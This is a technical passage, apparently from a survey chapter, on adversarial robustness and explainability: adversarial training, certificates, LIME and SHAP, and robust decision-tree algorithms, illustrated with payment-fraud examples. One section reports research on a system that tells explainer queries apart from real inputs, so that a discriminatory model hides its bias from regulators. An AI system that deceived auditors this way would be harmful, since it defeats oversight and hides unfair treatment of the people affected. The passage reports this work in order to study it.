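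| Images | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Ordinary training, PGD attack | Adversarial training, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 9.5 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 4.8 | 54.3 |
| ImageNette (larger photographs) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 1.6 | 12.2 |

PGD can miss a successful attack, so true adversarial accuracy may be lower than the figures in the last two columns. Defending a network can reduce its ordinary accuracy less on tabular data. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained one small network on phishing links and another on network traffic, with attacked examples making up 20% of the training data. Accuracy averaged over a range of attack strengths rose by 0.08 to 0.12, and ordinary accuracy fell by 2–4%.

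None of this makes a network easier to interpret. One of the image networks discussed below has 36.5 million weights, and adversarial training changes their values without reducing their number.

Two other defences seemed to work at first, but they mainly stopped the attacks that their inventors tried. Defensive distillation trained a second network on the softened outputs of a first, which left an attacker with almost no gradient to follow. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it in 2017. Defense-GAN replaced each image with the closest one that an image generator could produce, and classified that instead. In 2018, Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye cut its accuracy on handwritten digits to 55%.

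### Certificates for networks

Because of such failures, researchers wanted certificates for networks too. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, gets them by taking a vote. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of every copy, and has the network classify them all. The most common label becomes the prediction. If at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that label, and $p$ is above one half, no change shorter than

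$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is 0 at $p=0.5$, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99. The formula works because moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. If the move is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't shift far.

$R$ limits the straight-line length of the change, and an attacker who moves $d$ features by $\varepsilon$ each produces a change of length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p = 0.99$ and 30 features, $R$ is 0.23, so the certificate covers L-infinity perturbations of only about 0.04 per feature. The software also estimates $p$ from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

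Bound propagation needs no sampling. It starts with the range of values that each feature could take after an attack and works out the range that each unit could then produce, layer by layer. Take a toy network that scores payments made abroad, using the scaled amount $a$ and the scaled time $t$ since the previous payment:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\ 2a - t + 0.3)\ -\ \max(0,\ a - 0.3) .$$

The network flags a payment when the score is above zero. The €900 payment from the first section, made thirty minutes after the previous one, has $a = 0.45$ and $t = 0.5$, so its score is 0.55. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can choose any $a$ from 0.35 to 0.55 and any $t$ from 0.4 to 0.6. The first unit then lies between 0.4 and 1.0 and the second between 0.05 and 0.25. The score is therefore at least $0.4 - 0.25 = 0.15$, so the network flags the payment whichever of these values the attacker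 chooses.

The true minimum is 0.35. The bound is lower because it combines the first unit's value at $a = 0.35$ with the second unit's value at $a = 0.55$, and one payment can't have both amounts. In a deep network this gap grows from layer to layer, so the method often fails to certify inputs that are safe. Developers can train a network to keep the bounds tight, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

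Suppose a second network flags every payment by a customer born in another country, including this one. It ignores the amount and the time, so it too has a certificate that no change of up to 0.1 in either will clear the payment. The two certificates are identical, although one network based its decision on the payment and the other on the customer's birthplace. A network that flagged everything would have a certificate for every payment, however large $\varepsilon$ is. The invented fraud tree also has a certificate for this payment, but that certificate comes from the limits of the leaf, which are also the reason for the decision.

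### What LIME and SHAP estimate

Most teams use LIME or SHAP to explain a network's predictions. Both need only to send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

LIME makes altered copies $x'$ of the input $x$, collects the model's output $f(x')$ for each, and fits a linear function $g$ to the results:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\big[f(x') - g(x')\big]^2 + \Omega(g) .$$

The weight $\pi_x(x')$ is larger for copies close to the input, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes using many features. The explanation is the coefficients of $g$, which estimate how the output would change with each feature if the model were roughly linear near this input.

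SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in a set $S$ keep their values from the input and the other features take values from other cases in the data. The contribution of feature $j$, out of $d$ features, is the average difference it makes when it joins such a set:

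$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

The contributions add up to the difference between this output and the average output. Thirty features form about a billion sets, so software usually uses a sample of them.

The fraud tree is small enough to calculate SHAP values exactly. With fraud coded as 1 and legitimate as 0, the tree's average output over the twenty payments from the first section is 0.4. Its output for the €900 payment abroad is 1, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.6 among the features: 0.325 for amount, 0.325 for country and −0.05 for time since the previous payment.

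Time gets a share even though the tree never checked it, because SHAP averages over cases where the other features are unknown. If nothing else is known, learning that a payment was not rapid lowers the average output from 0.4 to 0.3. This is a correct comparison with other payments, but a customer could think the bank counted the timing in their favour.

SHAP also includes unrealistic cases in these averages. It combines the €900 amount with the timing of the two rapid payments, although none of the twenty payments was both large and rapid.

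In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of one decision informative if it narrows the set of models that could have made the decision to a less complex set. They proved that, by this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the reader already knows that the tree is shallow.

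### Hiding a biased model

The unrealistic inputs let a developer cheat. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and must let a regulator query it. They began with models that used only race or only gender. They trained a random forest of 100 trees to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP creates. The system passed real records to the biased model and altered copies to a harmless one, which used a feature unrelated to race or gender.

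They tested the method on COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants, crime figures for 1,994 American communities, and data on 1,000 German loan applicants. In the table, "hidden" means the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the original biased model.

| Data set | Sensitive feature | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
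|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME reproduced every biased decision. In one COMPAS case, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and LIME assigned the full 0.42 to the irrelevant feature instead.

SHAP was harder to fool, and a system built to fool LIME did not fool it. The SHAP version for Communities and Crime changed a quarter of the original model's decisions, presumably because the forest misclassified real records as altered, so it was also less discriminatory than the original. SHAP did better still when the harmless model used two irrelevant features instead of one: race lost its top ranking in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities.

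Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. They also multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product still exposed the bias when the detector was good enough to mislead one of the two methods, and it failed more gradually as detectors improved. They did not test the product against a detector built to defeat it, which a company would build once regulators adopted this measure.

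Other work suggests the problem goes beyond these two methods. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers have proved that a company can pass off an unfair model as fair, even if its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. An auditor who could read Slack and colleagues' biased models would have seen the bias at once, since each model was a single test on race or gender.

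Defences against evasion don't help here, because the attacker is the model's owner. A certificate might guarantee that the output stays the same when each feature changes by up to 0.1. But Slack and colleagues' version of LIME adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature, so almost all of its altered copies of an input fall outside that range, and the owner can make the model behave differently on them.

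### Robust networks have clearer gradients

There is evidence that robustness and interpretability are connected in image networks. A saliency map shows the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. For ordinary networks these maps often look like noise, but in 2019 Tsipras and colleagues reported that the maps of adversarially trained networks follow the outlines and features people notice.

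The maps of robust networks may also be more trustworthy. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a finding that someone can change an ordinary classifier's gradients at will without affecting its accuracy. Robust classifiers resist this because their training uses the gradients to build attacks.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain part of the effect with a one-layer model. If the score is $w \cdot x$, the best attack moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which shifts the score towards the wrong class by $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. Training against the attack therefore penalises the sum of the absolute weights. This pushes the weights of weakly relevant features towards zero, so the explanation uses fewer features.

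Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their proof covers two-layer networks and a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit as the number of units and the amount of data grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Their experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fit the theory.

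People do prefer the maps from adversarially trained networks. Bhusal and colleagues had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate maps from 1 to 5. Their average agreement that the map was sufficient to understand the decision rose from 2.08 for ordinary networks to 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. Smoothing the network's internal layers as well raised it to 3.33. The middle of the scale is 3, so the students on average neither agreed nor disagreed that an adversarially trained network's map was enough. The study measured opinions, and students can find a map convincing without being able to predict what the network will do.

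Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tested the reverse direction in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, asking whether training a network to have interpretable gradients makes it robust. They took saliency maps from an adversarially trained network and smoothed them by averaging over noisy copies of each image. They trained a new network on unattacked images, penalising large gradients and rewarding gradients that pointed in the same direction as the maps. For comparison, they used maps with shuffled pixels, maps from an ordinary network, and a method that only penalises large gradients. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGD attacks of size 0.2 on the MNIST digits and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

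| Training | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 9.3 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on large gradients only | 98.1 | 60.6 | 85.4 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled maps | 97.3 | 54.4 | 85.7 | 1.9 |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 98.0 | 56.0 | 84.4 | 1.8 |
| Maps from the robust network | 98.2 | 66.9 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial (the network that supplied the maps) | 99.4 | 73.0 | 90.3 | 25.4 |

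On the digits, most of the improvement comes from keeping gradients small, since even shuffled maps raise accuracy under attack from 9% to 54%. Meaningful maps add about another 13 points there, and on CIFAR-10 they account for almost the whole gain. The smoothed maps also did better than raw gradients from the same robust network (14.3 against 8.2 on CIFAR-10), which suggests that the new network was not simply copying its teacher.

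Still, the maps helped little unless they came from a robust network. Noack and colleagues therefore say the method is not a practical defence, because it requires training a robust network first, and on CIFAR-10 that network performs better than the one the method produces, with or without an attack. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) describes a related approach that uses LIME to find irrelevant or unstable features and suppresses them during training.

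So the link is real, but it only leads to a better saliency map. A map that highlights a bird's head shows where the network is sensitive, but not what change to the image would have made the network classify it as an aeroplane, or how the network combines the head with other features. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds that a stable map does not guarantee that the network relies on the right features.

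### Whether this carries over to tabular data

People judge a saliency map by recognising the object in it, which they can't do with a row of payment data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that outside images, the features of robust models often don't match patterns people can perceive, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

A short list of influential features would be useful for tabular data, since American lenders rarely need to give more than four reasons for a refusal. But a gradient is a weak basis for those reasons. It can show that a slightly higher income would have raised a refused applicant's score, but not how much income would have been enough, whereas a decision tree's split on income includes that number.

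Günther and colleagues' work on tabular data offers the best theoretical support for robust networks. They proved that a model's gradient is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because tiny, steep ripples can point the gradient in any direction without noticeably changing the predictions. The gradient becomes informative if the developer can guarantee that the model's slopes and curvature are low.

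Adversarial training moves networks in this direction but does not provide the guarantee. On all three of Bhusal and colleagues' image sets, it made the maps more likely to change when the network's output barely changed. On the phishing data, Rajhans and Khawarev found that small attacks could reorder the SHAP values of an ordinarily trained network while its prediction stayed correct. The features the network was most sensitive to shifted most.

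Lunk and colleagues' proof assumes that every feature varies continuously, which rules out yes/no features such as whether a card is abroad. Chalasani and colleagues did test adversarial training on two tables of data, one on mushrooms and one on spam email, and it again gave explanations with fewer features. Their model was logistic regression, which a person can read without a saliency map because it has one weight per feature.

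## Growing a tree that allows for an attacker

A small decision tree is easier to read than a defended neural network but often easier to attack, because ordinary training often puts its thresholds close to the data, where an attacker can cross them. Adversarial training can be adapted to address this. The algorithm still grows the tree one split at a time, but it scores each split by how well it would separate the classes if an attacker had moved the training examples.

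### Scoring a split after the attack

In the method that Chen and colleagues published in 2019, the attacker can change every feature of every training example by up to $\varepsilon$. Since a split tests only one feature, only examples within $\varepsilon$ of its threshold on that feature can cross. Chen and colleagues call these the ambiguity set. For a split on feature $j$ at threshold $\eta$ (eta), it is

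$$\Delta I = \{\, i : \eta-\varepsilon \le x_{ij} \le \eta+\varepsilon \,\} .$$

Ordinary training chooses the split with the lowest score $S$. Robust training assumes that the attacker arranges the ambiguity set in the worst possible way, and chooses the split whose score is lowest after that:

$$(j^*,\eta^*) = \arg\min_{j,\,\eta}\ \max_{\text{moves of } \Delta I} S .$$

(Chen and colleagues used information gain, where higher is better, so in their version the minimum and maximum change places.)

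Suppose a bank has 50 honest and 50 fraudulent payments and can split them in two ways. Split A separates them by whether the amount is above a threshold, and split B by whether the customer's account is new. Thirty of the thieves above the threshold could get below it by spending a little less, but a thief can't change the age of an account.

| Split | Left side | Right side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
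| A (amount), before the attack | 48 honest, 2 fraudulent | 2 honest, 48 fraudulent | 0.077 |
| A (amount), after the attack | 48 honest, 32 fraudulent | 2 honest, 18 fraudulent | 0.42 |
| B (account age), before and after | 42 honest, 8 fraudulent | 8 honest, 42 fraudulent | 0.269 |

Before the attack, both sides of split A have an impurity of $1 - 0.96^2 - 0.04^2 \approx 0.077$. Afterwards, the left side has 80 payments and an impurity of 0.48, and the right side has 20 payments and an impurity of 0.18, so the score is

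$$\frac{80 \times 0.48 + 20 \times 0.18}{100} = 0.42 .$$

Ordinary training picks split A and robust training picks split B. A tree with only split A would classify 96 of the 100 payments correctly if nobody tried to evade it and 66 if all 30 thieves did. A tree with only split B would classify 84 correctly in both cases.

The choice between A and B depends on how many thieves can cross. If only 13 could, A would score 0.266 and the algorithm would still choose it, but if 14 could, A would score 0.278 and the algorithm would choose B. The split with the lower Gini impurity can also make more mistakes. With 13 thieves crossing, the algorithm chooses A even though A gets 83 payments right, one fewer than B.

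### Finding the worst move

Each example in the ambiguity set can fall on either side of the threshold, so 30 examples allow $2^{30}$ arrangements, about a billion, and each extra example doubles the number. The algorithm must find the worst arrangement for every threshold of every feature. Chen and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard in general.

Gini impurity and information gain are easier than the general case because they depend only on how many examples of each class are on each side. The 30 thieves are interchangeable, so there are only 31 cases to compare, from none crossing to all of them crossing. Chen and colleagues also proved that the split gets worse as the percentage of honest payments that fall on the left and the percentage of frauds that do get closer together. Split A starts with 96% of the honest payments and 4% of the frauds on the left, so every fraud that moves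 left makes the split worse. Their algorithm moves examples until the two percentages are as close as possible. It may have to check every nearby example for each threshold, so the work can grow with the square of the number of examples.

That is too slow for boosted trees, where each example also has its own weight, so counting examples is not enough. Chen and colleagues therefore compare only four arrangements: no example moves, the whole ambiguity set goes left, the whole set goes right, or every example in it switches sides. This shortcut can underestimate the attacker. Suppose 50 honest payments lie far to the left of a threshold, another 50 lie far to the right, and 100 frauds lie just to the right of it. The frauds stay together in all four arrangements, so the score is always 0.33, which looks better than the 0.5 of the undivided group. But if half the frauds cross, each side has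 50 honest payments and 50 frauds, and the score is 0.5, the same as without the split.

Vos and Verwer found a formula for the worst arrangement, which makes both the search and the shortcut unnecessary. Their algorithm is called GROOT, for Growing Robust Trees. The formula is simplest when only fraudsters move. Let $L_0$ and $L_1$ be the numbers of honest and fraudulent payments that are certain to stay on the left, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ the same for the right. Another $I_1$ frauds can go to either side, and the attacker sends $x$ of them left. Gini impurity can also be written as $2p(1-p)$, so with $n$ payments in all the score becomes

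$$S(x) = \frac{2}{n}\left[\frac{L_0\,(L_1+x)}{L_0+L_1+x} + \frac{R_0\,(R_1+I_1-x)}{R_0+R_1+I_1-x}\right] .$$

The first fraction measures how mixed the left side is. It rises as frauds arrive, but by less each time, because one more fraud makes little difference to a group that already has many. The second fraction falls as frauds leave the right side, by more each time. The sum is therefore concave, which means that its graph has a single hump and no other peaks where a search could get stuck. At the top of the hump, the gain on the left exactly cancels the loss on the right:

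$$\left(\frac{L_0}{L_0+L_1+x}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{R_0}{R_0+R_1+I_1-x}\right)^2 .$$

The share of honest payments is then the same on both sides, and the answer to the split's question reveals nothing about fraud. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x^* = \frac{L_0\,(R_1+I_1) - L_1 R_0}{L_0+R_0} .$$

GROOT compares the whole numbers on either side of $x^*$. If $x^*$ is below zero or above $I_1$, it takes the nearest number that the attacker can reach. For split A, the formula gives $(48 \times 48 - 2 \times 2)/50 = 46$. The score rises with each fraud that crosses, up to 46, but only 30 can cross, so in the worst case all 30 do.

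This attacker wants to make the split useless, which is slightly different from what thieves want. If all 48 frauds on the right could cross, the attacker in the formula would move 46 and leave two, so that both sides were equally mixed. Real thieves would all cross, since each wants to avoid detection.

Vos and Verwer prove that the score is still concave when honest payments can move as well, but every arrangement that puts the same share of both classes on the left now ties for worst. GROOT picks the one closest to the original data and rounds it to whole numbers. In either case, the calculation takes the same time no matter how many examples can move. Most of the remaining work is sorting the values of each feature, which ordinary training also requires.

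### From one split to a whole tree

The best threshold against an attacker may be one that ordinary training never tries. Suppose the largest honest payment in the training data is €300, the smallest fraud is €650, and a thief can spend up to €200 less to avoid detection. Common software would put the threshold at the midpoint, €475, so the thief could evade it by spending €450. Any threshold from €300 to just under €450 would separate the training payments equally well and still catch the €450 payment.

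GROOT therefore tries up to three thresholds for each training example: the example's own value, and the two points at which the example comes within reach of the threshold or drops out of reach. With $n$ examples, there are at most $3n$ thresholds per feature. GROOT doesn't need to test any others, because no example changes sides or comes within reach between two neighbouring thresholds.

Categorical features, such as the type of shop, are harder to split. A quick method finds the best division of the categories into two groups for ordinary trees, but Vos and Verwer found no such method for robust trees, so GROOT tries every division. Ten categories give a manageable 511 divisions, but twenty give more than half a million.

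After choosing a split, the algorithm assigns the training examples to its branches. Ordinary training puts each example on the side where it falls, while GROOT puts it where the attacker would move it. If a tree did use split A, its left branch would receive 48 honest payments and 32 frauds instead of 48 and 2. Splitting that branch again would help little if it held only 2 frauds, but with 32 it can help a lot if another feature distinguishes the disguised frauds from honest payments.

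GROOT moves as few examples as it can and picks them at random from those within reach. In his doctoral dissertation, *Decision Tree Learning*, Vos (2025) explains that always moving those closest to the threshold could bias the branches, because these examples may also resemble each other in other features. Because the selection is random, two runs on the same data can produce different trees.

GROOT places each movable fraud in one branch, but a thief who sees the finished tree can choose either. If GROOT sent a fraud left, the right branch grew without it, and a later split there may create a leaf that classifies the thief as honest. This gets worse in deeper trees. An algorithm that chose all the splits at once would avoid the problem but take far longer.

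The parameter $\rho$ (rho), between 0 and 1, accounts for the possibility that not everyone who could evade a model will try. Vos and Verwer give the example of malware, where only some authors will rewrite their code to get past a detector. At $\rho = 1$, the attacker can move every movable example. At $\rho = 0.3$, GROOT returns 70% of the movable examples to their original sides before it calculates the score, both when comparing splits and when filling the branches.

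For split A, $\rho = 0.3$ means that 9 of the 30 thieves cross. The score is then 0.217, so GROOT chooses A over B. At $\rho = 0.5$, half of the thieves (15) cross, the score is 0.289, and GROOT chooses B. The bank therefore has to know whether more or less than about 45% of these thieves will adapt. The share who adapt may rise over time, because thieves have more reason to adapt once the new tree starts to block them.

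### Different limits for different features

An L-infinity perturbation treats every feature alike, which suits fraud badly. Chen and colleagues mention that their method can use a different $\varepsilon$ for each feature. GROOT also lets the limits differ by direction. The user gives each feature two numbers, the furthest an attacker can lower it and the furthest an attacker can raise it, and says whether one class or both can move. Vos had already described such limits in his master's thesis. For the fraud tree in the first section, a bank might write:

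| Feature | What a thief can do | Furthest down | Furthest up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | spend up to €200 less | €200 | 0 |
| Time since the previous payment | wait as long as necessary | 0 | no limit |
| Card outside its usual country | nothing | 0 | 0 |

Under these limits, GROOT would grow a different tree from the same twenty payments. The original tree catches the two small frauds by the time since the previous payment, but both thieves can wait longer. All twelve small payments then fall on the same side of the split, and the impurity is still 0.278. No other threshold on time would lower it either, so GROOT would not use time to split these payments.

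That may be too pessimistic. A thief can always wait, but waiting risks the owner reporting the card stolen. Limits of this kind can't represent that risk.

### TREANT's rules and budget

TREANT, which Stefano Calzavara and four colleagues published in 2020, assigns a cost to each change the attacker makes. The user describes the attacker with a list of rules. Each rule specifies a feature, the range of values to which the rule applies, how far the attacker can move the feature, and what the move costs. The total cost of the changes to each example cannot exceed the attacker's budget.

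For instance, one rule might let a thief cut an amount between €400 and €1,000 by up to €200, using 2 units of the attack budget, and another might let the thief wait up to ten minutes longer, using 1 unit. Suppose the budget is 3 units and the thief plans a €650 payment two minutes after the previous one. The thief can cut the amount to €450 and wait until twelve minutes have passed, which uses up the budget. Getting below €400 would take a second cut, and the two cuts alone would use 4 units, so a tree that flags payments above €400 would still catch this thief.

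TREANT is also greedy, but instead of using Gini impurity, it chooses the split and the predictions of the two new leaves together to minimise the loss after the attack. The attacker can send some examples to either side of the split, and TREANT counts each of these on the side where its loss is greater. That side depends on the predictions, and the best predictions depend on which side each example is on, so TREANT needs a numerical solver for every split it considers.

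TREANT's other main feature is attack invariance. As a tree grows, new leaves can give the attacker options that did not exist when the algorithm chose the earlier splits. GROOT has this weakness in deeper trees. TREANT records the attacker's best option on each example and accepts a later split only if it doesn't give the attacker a better one. Extra levels therefore can't raise the loss under attack on the training data.

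These features make TREANT slow. It computes every possible attack in advance, and each additional rule can double the number of combinations. Its running time also grows with the square of the number of examples, so ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as long, compared with slightly more than ten times as long for GROOT. In Vos and Verwer's first tests, GROOT was on average about a hundred times faster than TREANT.

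A later algorithm avoids part of this trade-off. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (2022) presents a method that has provable robustness and is about as fast as GROOT. The paper lists TREANT as also having provable robustness, and GROOT and Chen and colleagues' fast method as lacking it. This distinction concerns training, since certificates for a finished tree are exact whichever algorithm grew it.

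### How much robust training helps

Chen and colleagues tested single robust trees on three small data sets. For each test case a tree classified correctly, they measured the smallest change that would make the tree misclassify it, then averaged the results. Feature values ranged from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Accuracy, natural tree | Accuracy, robust tree | Smallest change, natural tree | Smallest change, robust tree |
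|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .942 | .948 | .173 | .463 |
| Diabetes | .747 | .688 | .060 | .203 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | .929 | .986 | .096 | .358 |

The attacker had to make changes about three times as large to fool the robust trees as to fool ordinary ones. On the diabetes data, the robust trees were six points less accurate on unaltered cases. They were more accurate on the other two data sets, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a threshold with few examples near it is also less affected by random noise. The test sets were small, however, and the gain on the ionosphere data amounts to four of 70 cases.

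Vos and Verwer ran a broader comparison on the fourteen data sets from the first section, under the same conditions (depth four, $\varepsilon = 0.1$) and with $\rho$ set to 1. The column for Chen and colleagues gives results for the four-case shortcut applied to Gini impurity. The table shows adversarial accuracy for only some of the data sets, but the last row is calculated from all fourteen.

| Data set | Natural | Chen and colleagues | GROOT | TREANT |
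|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .341 | .926 | .926 | .926 |
| Parkinson's disease | .174 | .800 | .826 | .821 |
| Spambase | .340 | .843 | .874 | .837 |
| Sonar | .049 | .336 | .432 | .500 |
| Climate simulations | .748 | .844 | .902 | .915 |
| Banknotes | .930 | .929 | .943 | .938 |
| Average of all fourteen | .559 | .749 | .769 | .766 |

GROOT's trees averaged 21 points more adversarial accuracy than natural trees of the same maximum depth. On spam email, the natural tree held up against an attacker about one time in three, while GROOT's tree held up almost seven times in eight and was no harder to read.

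The gains varied widely across the fourteen data sets. Breast cancer, Parkinson's disease, spambase and sonar account for nearly three quarters of the total gain. On five data sets, GROOT gained less than 1.5 points, in some cases because the attacker could do little harm to begin with.

A tree can also score well without having learned much. Of the 540 climate simulations, 494 ran to the end and 46 crashed, so always predicting success is right 91.5% of the time, with or without an attack. TREANT's tree did no better. On sonar, where 53% of the echoes came from metal, always guessing metal would have beaten the robust trees from all three methods, so none of them was worth using at this depth and attack strength.

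The differences between the robust methods are small by comparison. TREANT beats GROOT by seven points on sonar, but both results varied by about that much between splits of the data. Most of the benefit comes from allowing for an attacker at all, and exactly how the algorithm calculates the worst case matters less.

### What changed in the published version

The figures above come from the December 2020 preprint. Vos and Verwer published the work at a machine-learning conference in 2021 with new experiments, which Vos reproduces in his dissertation. In these, GROOT's lead over natural trees was about 33 points, up from 21. GROOT beat TREANT by just over one point on average, and the shortcut trailed both by about seven points, up from two.

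The new version scored splits the same way but changed the test, so the larger lead is no evidence that GROOT itself had improved. It scaled every feature to the range from 0 to 1, required every leaf to contain at least five examples, and set a separate $\varepsilon$ for each data set, from 0.05 for spambase, diabetes and wine to 0.3 for breast cancer. It also used different breast cancer data, with 683 patients and 9 features instead of 569 and 30, so the rise from .341 to .926 applies only to the preprint's data.

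The average also leaves out spambase, because TREANT had not finished training on its 4,601 emails when Vos and Verwer stopped it. On the remaining data sets, GROOT trained its trees in seconds and was between a thousand and a million times faster than TREANT. A fraud team that retrains its model every week can't wait days for a tree with four levels.

The more robust models, which in this test included ensembles, again tended to lose ordinary accuracy, here by up to five points. The dissertation chapter omits $\rho$, which would let a user trade some robustness for accuracy, and the formula for the case where only fraudsters move, but it keeps the option to let only one class move.

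### When the threat model is wrong

All of these gains depend on the real attacker resembling the one in training. The bank in the earlier example chose split B because thieves can't change the age of an account. But a thief who buys stolen card numbers can choose ones that belong to long-standing customers. Suppose that 30 of the 42 frauds on the right of split B cross to the left this way, and that the bank was wrong to think thieves could spend less, because they buy phones at a fixed price.

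| Split | Correct if the bank is right about the thieves | Correct if the bank is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary training) | 66 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| B (robust training) | 84 of 100 | 54 of 100 |

With the wrong threat model, robust training makes the bank choose the only split that its attackers can cross, so the bank would have done much better with no defence.

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues published an early method for hardening tree ensembles, which trained them against an attacker who changes a few features by any amount. Chen and colleagues report that, in experiments, the hardened model resisted that attacker better than an ordinary model did, but was noticeably easier to fool with small changes spread over many features.

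A tree can also be trained against too strong an attacker. When Vos and Verwer first compared TREANT with GROOT, they gave TREANT rules that let the attacker move a feature by $\varepsilon$ at a cost of 1, with a budget equal to the depth of the tree. The software let the attacker apply the same rule again at each split, so a feature could move by several times $\varepsilon$ during training. The resulting trees did poorly in preliminary tests against an attacker limited to $\varepsilon$. Vos and Verwer then changed the software to apply each rule only once per feature, and the table shows results from this corrected version.

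A common way to overstate the threat is to let both classes move when only one has a reason to. Suppose that no thief can cross split A, but 30 of the honest customers on its left could cross to the right by spending a little more. They have no reason to look like thieves, so the split is safe and gets 96 payments right. An algorithm that lets both classes move would give it a score of 0.42, the same as if 30 thieves could cross, and would choose B. The bank would then make 12 fewer correct decisions in every 100.

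The training data can't reveal such mistakes, because payments from before the tree was in use don't show how thieves will respond to it. People who know how thieves work may notice the mistakes, more easily if the tree is small. An investigator who sees that the tree relies on the age of the account can object that stolen cards from old accounts are easy to buy. The bank can then change the limits on that feature and retrain the tree.

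## How robust a tree of fixed size can be

Greedy methods such as GROOT and TREANT train robust trees but don't guarantee that the result is the best tree of its size. Suppose a bank wants a tree of depth three so that its investigators can read it. If GROOT's tree of that depth performs poorly under attack, the bank can't tell whether a better one exists. In 2022, Vos and Verwer published ROCT (Robust Optimal Classification Trees), which fixes the maximum depth and searches for the tree with the highest adversarial accuracy on the training data. They also found a limit on adversarial accuracy that no model of any size can exceed.

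### Turning the attack into constraints

ROCT solves the inner problem of adversarial training (finding the attacker's best change to the input) and the outer problem (choosing the tree) together. It counts a payment as an error if any leaf the attacker can get it into has the wrong label, then chooses the tree with the fewest such errors.

ROCT describes the tree with variables, and a general-purpose solver chooses all their values together.

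| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_{jm}$ | 1 if split $m$ tests feature $j$ |
| $b_m$ | the threshold of split $m$ |
| $c_t$ | the label of leaf $t$ |
| $\ell_{im}$ and $r_{im}$ | 1 if the attacker can send payment $i$ to the left or right of split $m$ |
| $e_i$ | 1 if the attacker can get payment $i$ misclassified |

The solver minimises $\sum_i e_i$, the number of errors, under three kinds of constraint. Each split must test exactly one feature, so $\sum_j a_{jm} = 1$. If the attacker can lower feature $j$ by up to $\Delta_j^-$ and raise it by up to $\Delta_j^+$, then a split on that feature must satisfy

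$$x_{ij} - \Delta_j^- \le b_m \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_{im} = 1, \qquad x_{ij} + \Delta_j^+ > b_m \;\Rightarrow\; r_{im} = 1 .$$

Both variables can be 1 for the same payment. With a threshold of €400 and changes of up to €200 in either direction, a €410 payment can go left or right, but a €900 payment can only go right. Finally, if the attacker can steer payment $i$ along the whole path to leaf $t$, and the leaf's label $c_t$ differs from the true label $y_i$, then $e_i$ must be 1.

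This problem can be solved with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) or maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT). A MILP solver minimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. A MaxSAT solver takes true/false statements, some of which must hold, such as the constraints above, and makes as many of the others true as it can. Here, the others are the statements that payment $i$ is not an error. MaxSAT can't represent a threshold as a number, so this version of ROCT has a true/false variable for each value that a feature takes in the data.

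The problem grows quickly with the number of payments and the depth of the tree. For 1,000 payments and a tree of depth four, with 15 splits and 16 leaves, ROCT needs 30,000 variables to record which way each payment can go at each split and 16,000 constraints to check the payments against the leaves. Vos and Verwer could prove that a tree was optimal only up to depth two for most data sets, and up to depth four for some. They expect ROCT to be useful for up to a few thousand examples with tens of features.

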